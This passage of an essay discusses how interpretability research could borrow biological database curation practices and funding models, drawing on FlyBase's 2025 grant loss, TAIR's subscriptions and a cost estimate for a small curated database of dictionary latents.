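Finding the evidence is harder when nobody supplies the right paper. In *FlyAOC*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) gave agents the names and short descriptions of 100 fly genes and a library of 16,898 papers. The agents had to recover what FlyBase's curators had recorded, with partial credit for closely related terms. The best setup with GPT-5 mini scored 54% for gene functions, 58% for where genes are active and 57% for old names. From memory alone, the same model scored 50%, 40% and 37%. Some of the missing credit may reflect gaps in FlyBase, because an agent could find a true fact that no curator had recorded.

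The model did poorly when the vocabulary had no suitable term. When Zhang and colleagues hid some GO terms and let the agent propose its own, only six of its 49 proposals exactly matched a hidden term. Interpretability has no shared vocabulary for features, so a curator there would face this problem constantly. A model's training data would also contain far less about a newly released feature dictionary than about a fly gene with a century of papers behind it.

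*Application of large language models to the annotation of cell lines* (Rogic, Mancarci and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o's annotations with earlier manual ones for more than 9,000 experiments. The model correctly identified the mouse strains in 77% of experiments and the cell lines in 59%. It also exposed errors by human curators in more than 200 experiments. On samples of 500 experiments, the best 2026 models tested were not statistically significantly better than GPT-4o. Many errors came from typing mistakes and inconsistent names in the original records, which a stronger model can't always resolve.

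Newer models than those tested were available by December 2026, so accuracy is probably higher now. Even so, PomBase's curators will check every annotation that AI extracts, and *Recent major changes to TAIR* describes the tools as helping curators, not replacing them.

Some of these checks should be easier to automate in interpretability than in biology. Software can confirm that a file exists, that its checksum matches, and that latent 157 is active on the passages a paper lists. It can also repeat a steering experiment if the authors have released their code, whereas a biologist's agent can't breed the flies needed to repeat a genetics experiment. Deciding whether the experiment supports the label is harder to automate. If one language model writes the label and a similar one reviews it, they may make the same mistake, so a person should check at least a random sample of the records and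 report the error rate.

### Which methods would transfer best

The table ranks these methods by how easily interpretability could adopt them, which is a matter of judgement.

| Rank | Method | Why it would or wouldn't transfer | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pre-filled author forms | Configuration files already contain much of a release record | A registry, and someone who writes to authors |
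| 2 | Language models as assistant curators | Software can check files and rerun some experiments | Human reviewers and written rules for evidence |
| 3 | Short citable reports | A failed steering test or a run with a new seed fits on one page | Referees, and employers who value such reports |
| 4 | Professional curators | The job would be similar, but the field has no established career in it | Steady salaries |
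| 5 | Credit for dictionaries | Downloads are easy to count, but papers often cite files imprecisely | Stable names and a habit of using them |
| 6 | Conference rules | Companies publish many results on their own sites | A registry, and organisers who enforce the rules |
| 7 | Labelling games | Language models now write labels cheaply | A task that people still do better |

Conference rules might deserve higher priority for academic work. A conference could require a registry identifier for each new dictionary, just as journals require approved gene names. But organisers can't require identifiers until someone is there to issue them, and a badly designed rule would fill the registry with careless entries.

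Professional curators rank fourth only because they are hard to fund, but the three methods ranked above them all need someone to do at least some of a curator's work. PomBase manages with two curators and a developer. A team that size could send a pre-filled form to every group that uploads a dictionary, check the replies, and follow up with groups that don't answer.

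## Paying for the infrastructure over decades

Even a small team of two curators and a developer needs funding for salaries every year, possibly for decades. Biologists have mostly funded their databases with research grants that last a few years each. One US agency supported FlyBase with such grants for more than 30 years, but FlyBase lost the latest one in 2025 for reasons unrelated to its work.

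### How FlyBase lost its grant

The National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), part of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), has funded FlyBase through Harvard University since 1992, but its support has shrunk. NIH's grant record shows an award of $3,335,768 for fiscal 2020. NHGRI's *Genomic Community Resources U24 Program* (2025) lists $2,127,948 for 2024, 36% less before adjusting for inflation. The 2024 award covered the first year of a renewed grant scheduled to end in January 2029.

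In May 2025 the US government cancelled FlyBase's grant, along with billions of dollars in other federal funding for Harvard, which it accused of failing to confront discrimination and antisemitism on campus. In The Transmitter's *FlyBase funding squashed amid Harvard grant terminations*, project leader Norbert Perrimon says FlyBase was in trouble only because its grant went through Harvard. The grant made up about 90% of FlyBase's funding and paid for the website, its server and about 16 employees.

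FlyBase's staff worked at four universities (Harvard, Indiana, Cambridge and New Mexico), but all four teams depended on the same grant and lost it together. FlyBase had also been collecting voluntary user fees for a few years, but it had reported them as income on the grant, so it lost access to that money too.

Harvard paid at first but refused further bridge funding on August 8. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Funding Cuts Endanger the Massive Fruit Fly Database*, Perrimon had applied to a programme for senior and tenure-track members of the Faculty of Arts and Sciences, but his main post is at the medical school. Harvard laid off all eight of its FlyBase employees, four of them part-time, and the New Mexico site lost its only curator.

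The other two teams found local money. FlyBase (2025) reported that Cambridge had one to two years of funding from European fly researchers, the Wellcome Trust and the university. Indiana had one year of funding from a professor's reserve funds and an NIH supplement to the Bloomington stock centre. By October the US teams had also raised about $150,000, according to The Transmitter's *Fly database secures funding for another year, but future remains in flux*. That is about 7% of one year's grant. Perrimon told the Crimson that most private foundations weren't interested, but FlyBase did receive what it called a generous gift from Seemay Chou, Jed McCaleb and The Navigation Fund.

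A federal judge ruled in September 2025 that the government had cancelled Harvard's funding unconstitutionally. By March 2026 NHGRI had restored the money for FlyBase's US teams but not the part that went to Cambridge, according to Virtual Fly Brain's *FlyBase Funding*. The grant had paid for five curators at Cambridge, according to the University of Cambridge's *Drosophila Genetic Database*. The curators record new mutations and artificial constructs and their effects, and Bloomington relies on their work when it adds new mutants to its collection. Virtual Fly Brain, an online atlas, also gets its gene and stock records from FlyBase, so it would stop receiving new ones if curation stopped.

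FlyBase now asks laboratories everywhere to contribute $250 a year for each fly researcher they employ, and warns that the database will otherwise freeze. The appeal page, last edited on July 15, 2026, gives no total for contributions so far. The old grant came to about $130,000 a year per employee. At that rate, five curators would cost roughly $650,000 a year, which would take contributions for 2,600 people, or a third of the researchers that Bloomington serves. British salaries may be lower, which would reduce the number of contributions needed, but fewer than a third of laboratories may pay.

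Steven Marygold, who led the renaming of the fly's RNA polymerase genes, is now setting up a subscription model for FlyBase, according to the International Society for Biocuration's *2026 Excellence in Biocuration Advanced Career Award Recipient* (2026). So an experienced curator is spending some of his time raising money for curation.

### Merging databases to save money

NHGRI had wanted to spend less on these databases long before the dispute with Harvard. In 2016 it was paying $17.6 million a year for five of them and told researchers to expect gradual cuts of 30–40%, according to BioEd Online's *Funding for model organism databases in trouble*. Saccharomyces Genome Database's *Support Model Organism Databases!* (2016) accepted that merging the databases had advantages but warned that a 30% cut would cripple their core functions. The Alliance of Genome Resources began that September.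 The American Society for Cell Biology later noted that NHGRI expected researchers to move to the Alliance and had started cutting the older databases' funding.

NHGRI's figures show how the money has moved since. Alliance Central is the grant for the shared platform.

| Resource | 2022 award | 2024 award | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlyBase | $2.61 million | $2.13 million | −18% |
| WormBase | $1.76 million | $1.44 million | −18% |
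| Yeast database | $1.59 million | $1.30 million | −18% |
| Zebrafish database | $2.11 million | $1.72 million | −18% |
| Mouse database | $2.93 million | $2.49 million | −15% |
| Alliance Central | $4.62 million | $4.58 million | −1% |

The five databases received a total of $9.1 million in 2024. If they are the same five as in 2016, their funding fell by 48% in eight years, or by 22% if Alliance Central is included. The cuts came well before the end of the merger, since FlyBase doesn't expect to finish moving until 2028. In 2021, Bellen, Hubbard and colleagues warned that cuts on this scale would slow biomedical research and waste resources through duplicated work.

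The Alliance did prove useful as a backup. The Alliance's grants went to other institutions and continued, so FlyBase's first emergency plan was to freeze its own database and keep two or three people to move the data across. Some services have already moved. For example, FlyBase (2026) lists its own version of BLAST, a tool for finding similar sequences, as unavailable and sends users to the Alliance's. Merging protects the databases if a single university loses its grants, but it does little if NHGRI loses its budget, because the merged databases still depend mainly on that agency.

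NHGRI's plan for its next round of grants would cover operations and maintenance, so established databases would no longer have to present their upkeep as innovative research. Grants could last up to five years and be renewed. The agency expects to spend up to $65 million a year on its whole portfolio of genomic resources, slightly less than the $68.6 million it lists for 2024. The programme excludes new and unproven resources, so a similar one for interpretability would not help anyone start a database.

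### Subscriptions at TAIR

The *Arabidopsis* database TAIR lost its funding from the US National Science Foundation in 2013, and its staff turned to subscriptions to support it. *Recent major changes to TAIR* reports that in August 2025 the subscribers were one country, 220 universities and other non-profit institutions, 10 consortia, 517 individuals and five companies. Institutions pay according to how much they use the database, whatever their size.

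TAIR subscribers get new data every week. Everyone else can download data that is at least a year old, and registered users get 50 free units a year to use on current data. Viewing a gene's page takes one unit and downloading a current data file takes 25. Teachers can ask for extra units. TAIR still releases its Gene Ontology annotations to the public every quarter.

*Recent major changes to TAIR* describes the income as reasonably stable over 12 years. It has paid for curation, though more slowly than at the peak of public funding, and for a complete rebuild of the website. Large projects are harder to pay for. When the team decided to re-annotate the *Arabidopsis* genome, it had no grant for the work, and everyone who had worked on earlier annotations had left. More than 100 scientists volunteered. The team had planned to finish by January 2024 but submitted the result in April 2025.

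A year's delay does little harm to someone looking up a plant gene, but it would matter much more in interpretability, where a year-old dictionary may be for a superseded model. Charging by the page would also discourage the most useful traffic, because interpretability researchers will mostly query a database with programs, which may request thousands of latents for one test. TAIR has had to block AI companies' bots because they slowed the site for human readers, and it asks people who want data for AI development to write to its curators instead. A database of latents could offer free bulk downloads and charge companies for guaranteed speed or technical support.

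### Stock-centre fees and European grants

Bloomington charges for flies, and user fees cover about 80% of the cost of its services, according to BDSC's *Funding Sources*. NIH and Indiana University provide additional support, including an NIH award of $842,777 in fiscal 2020. Fees suit a stock centre because every order takes up staff time, and a laboratory that wants to avoid paying again has to keep the flies alive itself. They suit a dictionary less well because each download costs the supplier almost nothing, and under a licence such as CC BY the first buyer could legally give it to everyone else. NDIF, which runs large models for researchers, is a better candidate for fees because each experiment uses expensive hardware.

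Fees don't fully protect a resource from cuts in public funding, because laboratories usually pay them out of their own grants. If a government cut funding for all fly research, Bloomington would presumably sell fewer flies and FlyBase would get fewer contributions in the same year.

European public funders have recently given more money to a few of the largest resources. In October 2026 the European Commission awarded €30 million to the protein database UniProt, €19 million to GENCODE, which annotates the human and mouse genomes, and €8 million to Europe PMC, a library of biomedical papers (Allueva y Álava, 2026, *European Commission grants €57 million to critical open data resources*). UniProt and GENCODE now have large funders in both Europe and the United States. The announcement gives no end dates, but if the UniProt grant lasts five years, it is worth €6 million a year, well above the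 $2.4 million that UniProt received from NHGRI in 2024.

The Global Biodata Coalition's *Safeguarding Global Biodata Resources in a Challenging Funding Landscape* (2025) reports that 32 of the 52 resources it considers most important receive US federal money, and estimates that 26 of them depend on it as their main or critical source. European funding isn't guaranteed either. The Wellcome Trust helped rescue FlyBase's Cambridge team, but it has ended its competitive funding for biological databases, according to *The missing link in FAIR data policy*.

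### What long-lived databases have in common

Heidi Imker, a librarian at the University of Illinois, interviewed people from nine long-running databases that had received US federal money. Imker's *Sustainability during instability* (2026) found that some were already coping with abrupt cuts and more competition for grants, and that staff were diverting effort from their normal work. Interviewees expected data to become harder to access and expertise to disappear. According to the University of Illinois Library's *Sustaining Critical Life Science Resources* (2025), many feared that their fields would go back to less coordinated research.

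Two of the nine had recently changed hosts. WormAtlas, a guide to the worm's anatomy, moved from one university to another. The Smithsonian Institution stopped hosting the administration of the Biodiversity Heritage Library, an archive of writing about species, after more than 20 years. The library now operates under a non-profit that handles its finances and legal affairs. Both moves suggest that a database can continue after leaving its host if someone is willing to take it over. VEuPathDB, another of the nine, is a group of databases about pathogens. It lost its NIH funding on September 15, 2024, one day after it began surveying its users about other ways to pay for the databases.

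Imker chose databases that had survived, so her interviews can't show how they differ from those that failed. *Sustainable funding for biocuration* cites an assessment that covered both. Of 326 databases in a 1997 catalogue, 62.3% were dead 18 years later. The survivors tended to have long-term funding from an institution or directly from a government, while dead or dying ones tended to rely on temporary support such as grants.

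This doesn't prove that the kind of funding made the difference, because institutions may prefer to support databases that are already valuable. For example, the crop databases with the most stable funding are those with their own line in the US agriculture department's budget, according to *AgBioData consortium recommendations for sustainable genomics and genetics databases for agriculture*. But these typically cover valuable crops with a large industry behind them, so they would probably have found it easier to get funding anyway.

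Some databases last without secure funding. *The billion-dollar case for sustaining palaeontology's digital databases* found that those more than 20 years old tended to use at least one of three approaches: relying on one or two dedicated people and free or cheap hosting, joining a larger cooperative, or drawing on hundreds of volunteer contributors. The first is the cheapest, but a database that depends on one person is at risk when that person retires or changes jobs.

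### Who pays for interpretability's infrastructure

Neuronpedia has relied on a one-year grant in 2024, later philanthropy, and small grants for particular jobs. Decode Research, the organisation behind Neuronpedia, asked for one such grant on Manifund, a site where donors fund individual projects. It wanted to produce 40 million browsable pages for the original Gemma Scope, with labels written by a language model, and had already made about a fifth of them. It planned to spend the whole grant on computing, so none of the money would pay for correcting the pages later.

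Another request on Manifund concerned staff, and the funder covered it in full. The funder regretted that the team member with the strongest research background had left and hoped that David Chanin, who has since joined Decode, would fill the gap. Losing one person evidently mattered a great deal, as it does for the palaeontology databases that depend on one or two people.

AI companies mostly contribute research artifacts rather than money that a database could spend on salaries. Google DeepMind paid to produce Gemma Scope 2, and Anthropic trained natural language autoencoders for Neuronpedia. Decode could not have afforded to make these, but each one adds files that somebody has to document and maintain.

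NDIF is funded by the National Science Foundation and based at a single university, which puts it in a similar position to FlyBase before May 2025. A dispute between the government and the university could interrupt the service even if everyone agreed that it was doing good work.

Most of the larger sums are for research or commercial products. In *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)*, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences asks for new methods to detect and reduce deception by AI models. A team could perhaps include some database work in a proposal, but the call isn't for maintaining a shared resource. Goodfire raised $50 million less than a year after its founding, according to its *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*. Menlo Ventures led the round and Anthropic took part.

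| Source of money | Amount | Duration | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHGRI grant for FlyBase | $2.1 million in 2024 | Nearly five years, before the cancellation | Curation, software and website |
| European Commission grant for UniProt | €30 million in total | Not in the announcement | Protein database |
| Schmidt Sciences call | $300,000 to $1 million per project | One to three years | New methods for detecting and reducing deception |
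| Goodfire's Series A | $50 million in total | No fixed term | Research and a commercial platform |

Goodfire raised more in one funding round than FlyBase would receive in 20 years at the annual rate of its last grant. Interpretability is therefore not short of money, but investors expect a return. Goodfire has published useful dictionaries for free, though it can stop whenever its business requires.

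### What a small curated resource would cost

The estimate below is for a database that keeps release records, labels and circuit records for other people's dictionaries, and runs standard tests on new dictionaries. It assumes PomBase's staff of two curators and a developer, plus a half-time manager. Staff costs include benefits and overheads, and are somewhat higher per person than FlyBase's average of about $130,000 because people with these skills can earn more at AI companies.

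| Item | Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Curators | Two, at $150,000 each | $300,000 |
| Developer | One, at $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Manager | Half of a $160,000 post | $80,000 |
| Storage | 100 terabytes at $20 per terabyte a month | $24,000 |
| Website | Servers and downloads | $36,000 |
| Labels | 10 million new latents, labelled and scored | $61,000 |
| Tests | 200 new dictionaries at $150 each | $30,000 |
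| Other | Accounting, legal advice, travel and training | $40,000 |
| **Total** | | **$771,000** |

The labelling cost is based on Paulo and colleagues' 2024 prices, about $6,100 per million latents. The testing cost assumes each dictionary needs the same 40 chip-hours and $30 in fees as Chanin's repeated runs, at $3 per chip-hour. The other figures are guesses. A hundred terabytes should be more than enough, since Gemma Scope 2's weights take up about four.

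Salaries make up three-quarters of the total, so the estimate depends mostly on pay. At FlyBase's average cost per employee, the total would fall to about $660,000. If every post cost twice the amount in the table, it would rise to about $1.35 million. Free computing for labels and tests would save only 12%.

The estimate leaves out the cost of training new dictionaries and running large models for users. Keeping Llama 3.1 405B available on eleven chips all year, at $3 per chip-hour, would add about $290,000, nearly as much as the cost of both curators. It would be better to leave running large models to NDIF and pay for its use when needed.

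The largest grant in the Schmidt Sciences call would last about 16 months at $771,000 a year. That is enough time to hire people and import existing records, but hardly enough for other researchers to start relying on those records.

### Comparing the ways to pay

The table compares five arrangements. The ratings are judgements based on the cases above. "Several hosts" means that institutions in different places each keep a full copy and employ some of the staff.

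| Option | Continuity | Independence | Open access | Exposure to one funder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core public grant | Up to about five years at a time | Good on scientific matters, but governments can cancel for other reasons | Usually full | High |
| Consortium of AI companies | Depends on each company's business, unless members pay in advance | Weak unless outsiders control the records | Full if the contract requires it | Moderate |
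| User fees | Steady once a field has enough paying users | Good | Usually limited or delayed | Low, though many users share the same funders |
| Endowment | Very good | Good after the donor has paid | Full | Low after the gift |
| Several hosts | Good for data, mixed for staff | Good | Full | Low only if each host has its own money |

An endowment would be the most secure option, but it requires a lot of money at the start. If the trustees spend 4% a year, the endowment must be 25 times the annual cost, or about $19 million here. That is less than half of what Goodfire raised in its Series A, so the sum isn't unrealistic for this field. But donors might reasonably hesitate to commit it to a database of latents while the field may still abandon latents. An endowment would make more sense after a few years, when the team could show that people used the records.

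User fees look unpromising in the early years. At the $250 a person that FlyBase suggests, the database would need about 3,100 contributors, which is 40% of the number of people who order flies from the Bloomington stock center. Charging both large institutions and individuals, as TAIR does, might work better, but TAIR had been free for more than a decade before it started charging, and by then its users knew they needed it.

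Five AI companies could cover the whole cost for about $154,000 each, probably less than any of them pays for one experienced researcher. But the database would test and describe the companies' own releases, and a company might be reluctant to pay for a record showing that its dictionary barely beats one with random weights. The contract could give control of the records to people who don't work for any of the companies, cap each company's share, and require payment for three years in advance. A company that disliked a result could then leave, but the database would keep the money it had already paid.

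A public or philanthropic grant would still be the best way to begin, because it doesn't require existing users or agreement among competitors. Company payments could then cover part of the cost while the team built up a reserve. FlyBase's frozen user fees are a good reason to keep that reserve in a separate legal body, where nobody can treat it as grant income. A reserve of about $390,000, enough for six months' costs, could let the team keep its curators while it looked for a new funder.

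A second host is worth paying for from the beginning, ideally in another country and with a contract from a different funder. FlyBase had four hosts and still nearly stopped, because one grant paid for them all. But Cambridge and Indiana raised emergency money from people and institutions that would probably not have given it to Harvard. For interpretability, the second host could be a university library with a small yearly contract to store the files, check that they still load, and employ one of the two curators.
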